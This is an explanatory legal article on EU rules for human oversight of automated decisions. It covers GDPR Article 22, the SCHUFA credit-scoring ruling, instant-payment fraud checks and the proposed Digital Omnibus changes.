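# Human oversight of automated decisions in EU law, and its application to opaque high-speed systems

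## What makes an automated decision hard to review?

In European Union law, the rules on human oversight of automated decisions are meant to keep people able to question and correct what computers decide. The general rules are in two regulations, which are EU laws that apply directly in every member state. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design some AI systems so that people can oversee them. Narrower laws cover trading, online platforms, payments, gig work and air travel. All of these laws depend on a person having time to look at what the machine did and being able to understand it, but many systems now in use are too fast and too opaque for that.

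### A refused payment

Suppose a customer of a Portuguese bank finds a flat on a Saturday evening and sends the landlord a 1,800-euro deposit by instant transfer. The landlord's account is new, and the customer has never sent a stranger that much. The bank runs a fraud model, a program that uses past payments to estimate how likely a new payment is to be fraudulent. The model gives the deposit a high score, and the bank's software refuses it perhaps two seconds after the customer pressed "send".

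Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), euro-area banks have had to offer instant euro transfers at any hour of any day since 9 October 2025. The money must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. In that time, the payer's bank checks the order and the funds, sets the amount aside and sends the payment, and the payee's bank credits the account and confirms. The fraud check must also happen within those ten seconds. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must tell the customer at once and restore the account.

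The bank's staff cannot intervene in this payment during the ten seconds. Afterwards, the customer can phone the bank, dispute the refusal or pay another way, but by then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. On Monday an analyst can review the case, clear the landlord's account and invite the customer to try again. The EU's 2015 directive on payment services requires the bank to tell the customer about the refusal, give the reasons "if possible" and provide a way to correct factual mistakes. The GDPR may also give the customer a right to human intervention, meaning that a person looks at the decision, if the refusal affects the customer seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

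A new payment services regulation would change some of this, but it is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, the payments practitioner Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament's second reading was still to come. Under the Council's compromise text, a bank that suspects fraud in an ordinary transfer would have to suspend it and try to reach the payer before deciding. The duty to contact the payer would not apply to instant transfers. The bank would decide from its own monitoring and other information it holds, and would have to give the customer specific reasons for a refusal within the same ten seconds, unless another law forbids it. No employee can write reasons that fast, so software would have to produce them.

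Several organisations may be responsible for the refused deposit. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it in its work. A bank that buys its fraud model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually both. The Act's human oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which are those in a category the Act lists. One listed category is scoring people's creditworthiness, but it excludes fraud detection, so the model that refused the deposit falls outside it.

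### Three places for a human reviewer

A bank could involve a person in any of three ways. In *review before effect*, a person examines the individual case before the decision takes effect. For example, the payment waits in a queue until an analyst releases or refuses it. In *review after effect*, a person examines the case after the decision has taken effect, usually because someone contests it, as the customer does on Monday. In *system-level oversight*, people set limits, test, monitor and can stop the system, but they do not examine each decision. The fraud team chooses the score above which the software refuses a payment, counts how many honest customers it turned away each week, and shuts the model down if the count jumps. A trading firm's kill function, which cancels all of an algorithm's outstanding orders at once, is also a form of system-level oversight.

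In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. With a gate, the process cannot produce a decision unless the person contributes. With a switch, the process runs by itself, and the person can prevent or change the result. They place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human is busy, asleep or overwhelmed, nothing happens at level 5 but the machine's decision stands at level 6, even though the scale treats the change as just one more step towards automation.

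The kind of review a system has depends on what a person can still change, not on how much time has passed. If a benefits office holds a day's decisions overnight and an official checks them before the letters go out, Baum and Laux count that as intervention in time, because the official can still change each result. A person watching a car brake in an emergency sees it happen but cannot change it. Someone can still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate kind of control, over the range of decisions the system may make. Their scheme also includes periodic review of logs, which corrects the system's later behaviour. It has no separate category for an appeal that reverses one past decision, although that review matters most to the person whose deposit was refused.

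"Human oversight" has different meanings in this literature. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, uses it for human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. For Baum and Laux, that judge is a gate, while an overseer is a person prepared and placed to monitor the system and step in, who need not take part in every decision. An author who finds that human oversight fails may therefore be talking about the judge, while a lawyer who says that the AI Act requires it may mean the person monitoring the system, so both claims can be true.

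Having a person approve a decision does not guarantee meaningful oversight either. An official who clicks "approve" on every file has no real influence on the outcome, even if the process requires that click. A decision in which no person has such influence is a *solely automated decision*, the kind that triggers Article 22. Even a sincere official may go along with the computer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

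### The time available

A large number of decisions makes review expensive, but not by itself impossible. If a bank handles a million payments a day and its model flags one in a thousand, analysts who need ten minutes for each flagged payment will spend about 167 hours a day on them, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A bank can hire that many analysts, but hiring more would not help it meet a ten-second limit for each payment, because each analyst would still need ten minutes.

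EU lawmakers found that sanctions screening of instant transfers left too little time for human review. Many banks used to compare the payer and payee of every transfer with the lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. According to the preamble to the instant payments regulation, this flagged a very high number of transfers, most of which proved harmless once someone checked. Nobody could check instant transfers in time, so banks rejected the flagged ones. The regulation now requires banks to check their own customers against the lists at least once a day and to stop screening each instant transfer for this purpose, so the checks happen when there is time for them. This is harder to do for fraud, because a sanctions list exists before the payment does, while the grounds for suspecting fraud often lie in the payment itself.

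Other automated decisions take very different amounts of time. Some of the times below are legal limits from EU rules on timestamps in trading, the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online and the Dutch General Administrative Law Act. No comparable limit applies to advertising auctions or credit scores, and their times are rough orders of magnitude from industry practice.

| Decision | Typical time | Source of the figure |
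|---|---|---|
| Order from a high-frequency trading firm | Microseconds to milliseconds | EU timestamp rules, which since 2018 have required such firms to record orders to the microsecond or finer |
| Auction for an advertisement on a web page | About a tenth of a second | Industry practice; the auction has to finish while the page loads |
| Instant payment in euro | Ten seconds at most | Instant payments regulation (European Union) |
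| Removal of online content | Seconds or less for an automatic filter; one hour after an authority's removal order | Industry practice for filters; terrorist content regulation for orders |
| Credit score | Seconds | Industry practice |
| Benefit claim | Days to weeks; by default at most eight weeks in the Netherlands | General Administrative Law Act |

A person can review a decision on a benefit claim before it takes effect, but there is no time to do this for a trading order. Credit scoring is harder to classify. The computer needs only seconds, but a loan applicant can usually wait a day, so a lender that decides instantly does so by choice. Instant payments, by contrast, are fast because the law requires it.

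### Opacity, and what disclosure can cure

More time would not help an analyst who cannot tell why the model flagged a case. A system is *opaque* if neither the people it affects nor its overseers can tell why it produced a given output. In a 2016 article, *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which need different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. The bank knows which signals its model uses but keeps them secret, partly to protect its investment and partly because fraudsters would study the list. Sometimes the law requires secrecy. Under the payment text from the Council of the EU, a bank that tells a customer about a blocked payment must not reveal that it has analysed or reported the payment under anti-money-laundering law. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, and a bank can disclose to a supervisor or a court what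 it withholds from the public.

Disclosure alone does not overcome a lack of expertise. If the bank had sent the customer its source code, the customer would have been no better off, and neither would most branch employees or most judges. It would help them to have the system explained in ordinary language, to receive training, or to have an expert read it on their behalf.

The third source of difficulty is the complexity of the model, which is a problem even for experts. One common design for fraud detection uses several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the payment, such as whether the payee's account is less than thirty days old or whether the amount is above 1,000 euros, and the answers lead to a small positive or negative number. The score is the sum of those numbers. With 500 trees of six questions each, the deposit's score rests on 3,000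 answers, many of them about the same few facts in different combinations. An engineer with full access can print every answer and recompute the score exactly, but still be unable to give a reason that a customer or a court would accept as an explanation. Publishing the model would not solve this, because the engineer already has access to it. Some techniques estimate which inputs weighed most, but their results are approximations of the calculation.

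A model's complexity matters less to a reviewer who can set the model aside. The analyst on Monday does not need to understand the 3,000 answers, because she can call the customer, read the tenancy agreement and decide the case afresh. An overseer who has to judge whether the model itself is sound cannot set it aside, and neither can anyone who must decide within ten seconds, when the score is almost the only information available.

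### Where the rule came from

The worry behind Article 22 predates these systems. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Its Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human conduct on automated processing that profiled a person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such processing, but not as the *sole* basis of their decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The word "sole" has stayed in the rule ever since, and its meaning is still disputed.

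The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive (95/46/EC). A directive, unlike a regulation, sets a result that each member state must reach through its own legislation, so the details varied between countries. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In 1992, while the directive was still a proposal, the European Commission had warned that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias without using the term, but Article 15 as adopted covered only decisions made without a human.

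The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 kept the word "solely" and dropped the condition that the processing be meant to evaluate personal aspects. The directive had given one example of a safeguard, a chance to put one's point of view. The GDPR added the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Data Protection Board have done most to shape how the article is read. The Court answers questions from national courts about the meaning of EU law, and its answers bind courts throughout the Union. The Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, publishes guidelines that those authorities generally follow but that no court has to accept.

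## When does the GDPR restrict a decision made by a machine?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them "similarly significantly". It therefore applies only if there is a decision, a machine alone made it, and it affects the person seriously enough. If any of these elements is missing, the controller may let the machine decide, subject to the GDPR's general rules on personal data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the same test but counts four elements, because it separates "solely" from "automated", as the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave did.

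Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives examples but does not bind courts as the articles do. The data protection authorities set out their own reading in guidelines whose final version dates from February 2018. These still appear to be current, since the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) includes no revision of them in its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026), and its topic page, *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking*, listed no replacement in June 2026. The Board is writing joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list AI decision-making among the topics of the joint guidelines, and *A view from Brussels*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in mid-2026 that a first draft could come soon.

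### Decisions and their effects

The GDPR does not define "decision". According to recital 71, it "may include a measure", such as online recruitment without any human intervention or the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A decision is different from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's traits, such as their reliability or health. A shop that sorts its customers into types has profiled them but has not yet decided anything about them. A system can also make automated decisions without necessarily profiling anyone, and the authorities' guidelines give the example of issuing speeding fines purely on camera evidence.

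There is a separate dispute about how much human influence it takes before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The effect on the person is harder to determine in advance. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract, refusing child benefit or turning a traveller away at the border. Other effects must be "similarly" significant. The 1995 directive did not contain the word "similarly", and the authorities concluded that the effect must now be about as significant as a legal one. They ask whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing someone credit, a job, medical care or a university place can qualify.

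SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked official records to find possible welfare fraud and produced risk reports on the people it picked out. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a Dutch court held that submitting a risk report had no legal effect but did affect the person significantly. The court left open whether Article 22 applied, because it was judging the SyRI legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Its reasoning still implies that a report that only marks someone out for investigation can have a serious enough effect to fall within Article 22.

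### Prohibition or right

Article 22 is worded as a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object, so one could read it as letting companies use solely automated decisions until somebody complains. Another reading is that it prohibits such decisions from the start, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The difference matters most to people who never learn that a machine decided about them. Under the first reading, they would not know to invoke the right, so it would not protect them, and a data protection authority would have no breach to act on.

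The authorities read the article as a prohibition. Recital 71 provides that such decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The exceptions also support this reading, since a company would hardly need explicit consent for something it could do until the person objected.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) agreed in December 2023 that Article 22(1) contains "a prohibition in principle", which a controller can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. Its reasoning was brief. It cited its Advocate General, who gives the judges a public opinion before they rule, and read the exceptions together with recital 71, much as the authorities had done.

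### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores people by estimating how likely they are to do something, such as repay a loan. It places each person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have.

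OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used and how much weight each one had, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, and in October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a solely automated decision.

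The Court held that an agency that produces a score automatically is making a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on that score to conclude, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. No one disputed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the scoring as automated in its question. That court had also found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly, at the very least.

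The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not owe OQ the GDPR's special explanation of automated decisions. The bank might owe her that explanation but could not give it, because a bank generally receives the score without the details behind it. The other conditions of Article 22 would also not apply to SCHUFA's calculation, even though it had largely determined the outcome. The Court saw a risk that companies could get around the article by dividing the work in this way.

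Some lawyers had expected the division to keep credit scoring outside the rule. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an older article reposted that year, took this view because in theory the score only assists the person who decides. It also predicted that Article 22 would see little use, as its predecessor had been a "dead letter". After SCHUFA, a bank employee's signature on the refusal is not enough to take the score outside Article 22, because she had no part in the agency's calculation. The result depends on how much weight she gives the score. If she reads the applicant's payslips and regularly lends to people with low scores, she probably does not draw strongly on it.

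The reasoning also applies outside credit. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that produce scores for others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it covers many AI scoring services, even where a human elsewhere nominally makes the decision.

The solution has awkward consequences, though. Whether an agency has made a decision depends on what another company does with the score, so the same score can count as a decision for one lender but not for another. Human intervention at the agency is also of limited use to the applicant, because a SCHUFA employee can correct the data behind a score but cannot grant the loan.

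### What followed in Germany

The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only candidate was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allowed companies to use a score if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the underlying data were relevant and if the data were not exclusively addresses. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the section because it covered using a score, not producing one. The Court of Justice added that if section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

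Other people sued credit agencies in the civil courts, where it was easy to show that the scoring was automated. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court's judgment, describes the scoring as a mass calculation by computer without human involvement. It was harder to show that a lender had relied on the score. In 2025 a Bavarian appeal court took the view that Article 22 gives no general right to an order against scoring, because a court has to examine in each case whether a decision depended decisively on the score.

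In four cases against SCHUFA that reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, the claimants considered the scoring opaque and SCHUFA's information about it inadequate (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the court set aside the earlier judgments and sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explained that people can demand details of the calculation if a company relies heavily on the score when deciding on a contract. Its headline described the ruling as favouring the data collectors. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reported that SCHUFA did not have to disclose anything more for now, but that the court had strengthened consumers' position on proof. The change on proof may matter more in the long run, because a rejected applicant can rarely see how a bank uses a score.

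The rulings received little attention, partly because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model. In the guest comment *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warned against dismissing them as outdated for that reason and called them a dangerous choice of direction. The condition about contracts does delay transparency in this way, because someone who wants to check a score before applying for a loan has no lender's decision to cite.

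The German parliament took more than two years to respond to the *SCHUFA* judgment. In February 2024 the government adopted a bill to replace section 31 with a new section 37a on scoring. In its lobbying register entry, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (2024), the company SCHUFA described the new section as a secure legal framework that would preserve and extend the old consumer protections. The bill did not pass, but the Bundestag adopted a section 37a on 17 April 2026 as part of the act implementing the EU's new consumer credit directive. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the act, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), on 18 May.

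Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, supported the reform's aim of legal certainty but thought the February draft failed to achieve it. It objected in particular to an outright ban on using address data, whereas section 31 had forbidden only scores based solely on such data. The research institute iff welcomed the act in *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026) for strengthening borrowers' rights, including against the risks of credit scores.

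The Court of Justice ruled on automated decisions again on 27 February 2025. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, included in *Signposts from Luxembourg*, Mondaq's survey of the Court's 2025 data protection rulings, concerns what a controller must explain about such a decision. In September 2025 a court in Lübeck asked the Court about an earlier stage of scoring. According to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, it asked whether companies may send customer data to credit agencies in bulk without the customers' consent.

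### An auction, a payment and a driver

Three fast decisions show how the test works outside credit, starting with an advertising auction. While a web page loads, software sends information about the visitor to advertisers' computers, which estimate the value of reaching that visitor and bid for the space. The winner's advertisement appears with the page. If the bids are based on a profile of the visitor, the auction uses personal data. No person takes part, and choosing the advertisement is probably a decision in the Court's broad sense.

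Most auctions nevertheless fall outside Article 22 because their effect is too small. The authorities gave the example of a fashion shop advertising to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. They were more worried about advertisers who know that someone is in financial difficulty and regularly show them ads for high-interest loans, which they may accept and so fall further into debt. But this harm can build up over hundreds of auctions, none of them serious by itself, so a rule about individual decisions is poorly suited to addressing it.

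The case of the Portuguese bank customer whose deposit was refused is less clear. The refusal is a decision, and because the bank has ten seconds to make it, it must be solely automated. If the bank bought its fraud score from another company and refuses nearly every payment with a high score, the reasoning in SCHUFA may make that score a decision too. Whether Article 22 applies again depends on the refusal's effect on the customer, which lawyers could argue either way.

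The customer could claim a legal effect, because the authorities include changes to a person's rights under a contract, and banks have a contractual duty to carry out payment orders. The bank would reply that its terms allow it to refuse suspicious orders, so the customer lost no right. The argument would then turn to the practical consequences. If a bank refuses a 30-euro purchase and the customer pays with another card, the effect is much smaller than losing a legal right. If the refusal leads to the loss of a flat, the effect might be comparable. The model has no information about what depends on the payment, so it cannot distinguish these cases. But the authorities' test concerns what a decision could do to someone, so the bank has to consider beforehand what harm its refusals are likely to cause. Recital 71 also suggests that Article 22 covers the more serious fraud decisions. It lists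 fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise solely automated decisions, and no such authorisation would be necessary if Article 22 never applied to fraud decisions.

The effect on a driver is usually clear. Suppose that a ride-hailing company's software finds a pattern of trips that looks fraudulent and suspends the driver's account, so the driver cannot work until the company restores it. A ten-minute suspension might be too slight for Article 22 to cover, but one that costs several days' income is probably serious enough, and ending the contract has a legal effect. Whether Article 22 applies then depends mainly on the word "solely". The article covers the suspension if the software acted alone, but not if an employee with real influence on the outcome examined the case first. The company can often leave the account open until an employee has looked at the trips, unless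 passengers may be in danger.

None of the elements concerns speed. The auction is the fastest of these decisions and usually falls outside Article 22, while a batch of benefit refusals that takes a computer all night is covered if no official has a real influence on them. Speed matters indirectly, because a very short deadline rules out human involvement before the decision takes effect. The controller must then show that the effects are minor or rely on one of the exceptions, none of which covers decisions simply because they are too fast to review.

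### Decisions about no one in particular

Article 22 protects only a "data subject", meaning an individual the data identify or could identify. This leaves out many of the fastest systems. A trading algorithm that buys shares for a bank's own account works with prices and orders and makes no decision about an individual. If a fraud model refuses a transfer by a limited company, the company cannot rely on Article 22, although a self-employed plumber could. If a supermarket chain uses software to choose which branch to close based on sales totals, the choice is not a decision about any individual employee, even if a hundred people lose their jobs as a result.

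The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under draft guidelines from the Board, summarised by Europrivacy and open for comment until 30 October 2026, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. The GDPR does apply, however, when a controller applies general statistics to an identified customer. In one of the authorities' examples, a credit card company lowers a customer's limit because of an analysis of other people who live in the same area and use the same shops. That is still a decision about the customer, even though it is not based on the customer's own repayment history.

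## When may a machine decide alone?

A controller may leave a decision covered by Article 22 to a machine on any of the three grounds in Article 22(2): the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The controller must show that its ground applies. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also provide safeguards such as human intervention. Article 22(4) further limits decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

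### Necessity for a contract

The article leaves some doubt about whether the decision or its automation has to be necessary. A lender cannot make a loan without deciding whether to lend, so the decision itself is always necessary. If that were enough, the exception would cover almost every automated decision to accept or refuse a customer's request. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the automation must therefore be necessary, and it is not if a less intrusive method would also be effective.

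The Court of Justice read similar words strictly in a 2023 case about Facebook's collection of personal data. It held that using personal data is necessary for a contract only if the use is objectively indispensable to something the contract is meant to give the person. A use is not necessary merely because the contract mentions it or because it is helpful.

If the same test applies to Article 22, speed can make automation necessary when the customer is entitled to a result faster than any person could deliver it. An instant transfer probably qualifies because of its ten-second limit, though the bank might still have to explain why it could not offer an ordinary transfer, which would leave time for a human check. An instant loan is a weaker case, because the lender sets its own deadline. The lender may argue that it is selling speed, but under the Court's test a company cannot make something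 indispensable just by advertising it. A strict reading therefore makes full automation easier to justify for services that are too fast for a person to perform than for slower ones.

Volume is a different argument, because a company can usually handle more cases by hiring more people. The guidelines still accept that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. In their example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular job may need software to draw up a shortlist. Reading 20,000 applications at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or a month's work for ten people, which a large employer could afford. The authorities seem to accept high cost as a reason to automate, but they do not say how high it must be.

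### Authorisation by law

A law can authorise solely automated decisions if it applies to the controller and lays down suitable safeguards. According to recital 71, the authorisation should be express. A controller authorised by such a law does not have to prove that a human could not have done the work, because the legislator has already weighed speed and cost against the risks.

These laws differ between countries. German law lets insurers decide claims automatically if they grant the customer's request, or if they apply binding fee rules for medical treatment and offer human intervention when they do not pay in full. In 2018, France allowed public authorities to make more automated decisions. Its Constitutional Council upheld the change on the understanding that authorities would not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without their control and approval. This rules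 out some self-learning systems, regardless of their speed.

A fast service can use this ground only if legislation provides for it. EU law sets the time limit for instant transfers and requires banks to monitor payments for fraud, but neither rule expressly allows software to refuse a payment alone. A bank could argue that the permission is implied, since nobody could comply with both rules by hand, but the word "expressly" in recital 71 counts against this. The proposed payment services regulation would come closer to an authorisation, because it provides for banks to decide on suspicious instant transfers based on their own monitoring.

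### Explicit consent

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the person, who can withdraw it at any time. Even a fast service can ask for it in advance. A bank, for example, can ask when the customer opens the account, long before any payment. But consent must also be freely given, which is harder to ensure. It may not be free if a company makes a service conditional on consent that the service does not require, or if one side has much more power than the other. A driver who depends on a ride-hailing app for income can hardly refuse to accept automated suspensions.

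Consent works best when the controller offers a real alternative. A lender could let applicants choose between an automated decision now and an employee's decision tomorrow. A bank cannot offer that choice for an instant transfer. If the customer refuses or withdraws consent, the bank must either send payments without an automated fraud decision or withhold a service that EU law requires it to offer. Consent therefore suits the instant loan better than the instant payment, while the contract exception suits the payment better.

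Both exceptions also leave out people on the other side of a transaction. The landlord who was waiting for the deposit has no contract with the customer's bank and has not consented to its automated decision. If the refusal affects the landlord seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, the bank would probably need a law that authorises the decision.

### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) forbids basing these decisions on what the GDPR calls special categories of data. These include data about health, sex life, ethnic origin, religious and political beliefs and trade union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Even when a decision is necessary for a contract, the controller may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards.

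This is a problem for banks, because a payment history can show donations to a church, union fees and bills from a clinic. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. The case concerned Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Under that ruling, a fraud model that uses a customer's whole payment history is likely to process sensitive data, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

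It is harder to tell whether a particular refusal is "based on" those data. An engineer may be unable to separate the effect of a monthly union fee from that of the thousands of other answers behind a score. The bank can reduce the risk by removing such payments from the model's input, although other information may still stand in for them.

### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The bill is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, sets out the Commission's wording and the Council's changes to it.

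The Commission proposes to replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a conditional permission. A decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only on one of the same three grounds. The contract ground would apply even if the decision could be taken "otherwise than by solely automated means".

The law would allow the same automated decisions if its prohibition ("not unless") were reworded as a permission ("only where"). The wording could still influence judges, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the law permitted automation on certain conditions.

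The change to the contract exception would have a larger effect. A lender would no longer have to explain why an employee could not make the decision the next day. As far as the GDPR is concerned, a ride-hailing company could have software suspend a driver under the contract even if its staff had time to review the case first. The company would still have to offer safeguards afterwards. Under recital 38 of the bill, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated options, whereas the authorities' guidelines also allow a comparison with human review.

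### The Council's changes

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the bill in February 2026. Much of the attention went to another part of the bill, the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the two bodies opposed this definition because of its possible effect on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

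The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed its position on Article 22 more than once. Its first draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

In April the Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work, reintroduced an amendment in a different form. It explained in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) that it had kept both the prohibition with limited exceptions and the reference to a person's right. The three exceptions would stay as they are in the GDPR. The Presidency moved the point about necessity to recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. It had considered the joint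 opinion when preparing the whole draft, but attributed the new text on Article 22 to requests from several delegations.

This compromise keeps the form of the current rule but moves its meaning towards the Commission's proposal. Since recitals do not bind courts, a judge could follow recital 38 and accept an instant lender's reliance on the contract exception, or decide that "necessary" in the article still requires more than convenience. The June draft increases this tension between article and recital. The test in its article is whether "such processing" is necessary, which suggests that the automation itself must be necessary, but under the recital, automation is not ruled out just because a human could make the decision. The draft also keeps the limit on sensitive data.

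The Council was due to agree its position at the end of June. *Digital Omnibus*, an account of the negotiations by the trade association AAVIT, reports that the item was taken off the agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection", 2026).

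The June wording on Article 22 may have changed before the final mandate (document 14756/26), as at least one other part of the bill did. In April the Presidency removed a proposed article on using personal data for AI, but it was back in the October text, as noyb's *AI* (2026) pointed out. White describes the main points of the mandate without mentioning Article 22, so the April note and the June draft are better evidence of the Council's direction than of its final wording.

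### Where Parliament stands

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members of Parliament then proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy.

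Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl, and only then can it start negotiating a final text with the Council. The heads of state and government had asked for agreement on all pending omnibus bills before the end of 2026. Until a final text is adopted and applies, controllers must follow the current Article 22.

### Arguments for and against the change

The Commission's main argument is legal certainty. A bank that lends both online and through branches might fear that its online automation counts as unnecessary because its branch staff can make the same decisions. The guidelines do not specify how much extra time or expense the bank must accept before it may automate. The Commission's version would remove that doubt. The Commission also maintains that the omnibus as a whole is not meant to weaken protections.

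Business groups want simpler rules and have criticised the Council for retreating from the omnibus bill. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("the Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected to letting the body that enforces the GDPR define its scope alone. That objection was about the definition of personal data, but a similar one could be made about Article 22, since much of the practical guidance on "necessary" comes from the authorities that enforce it.

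Lawmakers could make the rule just as clear by allowing automation only where no person could decide in time, so legal certainty alone is not a reason to prefer the Commission's version. This stricter rule would protect people more but cost businesses more, so the underlying disagreement is about who should pay for human review.

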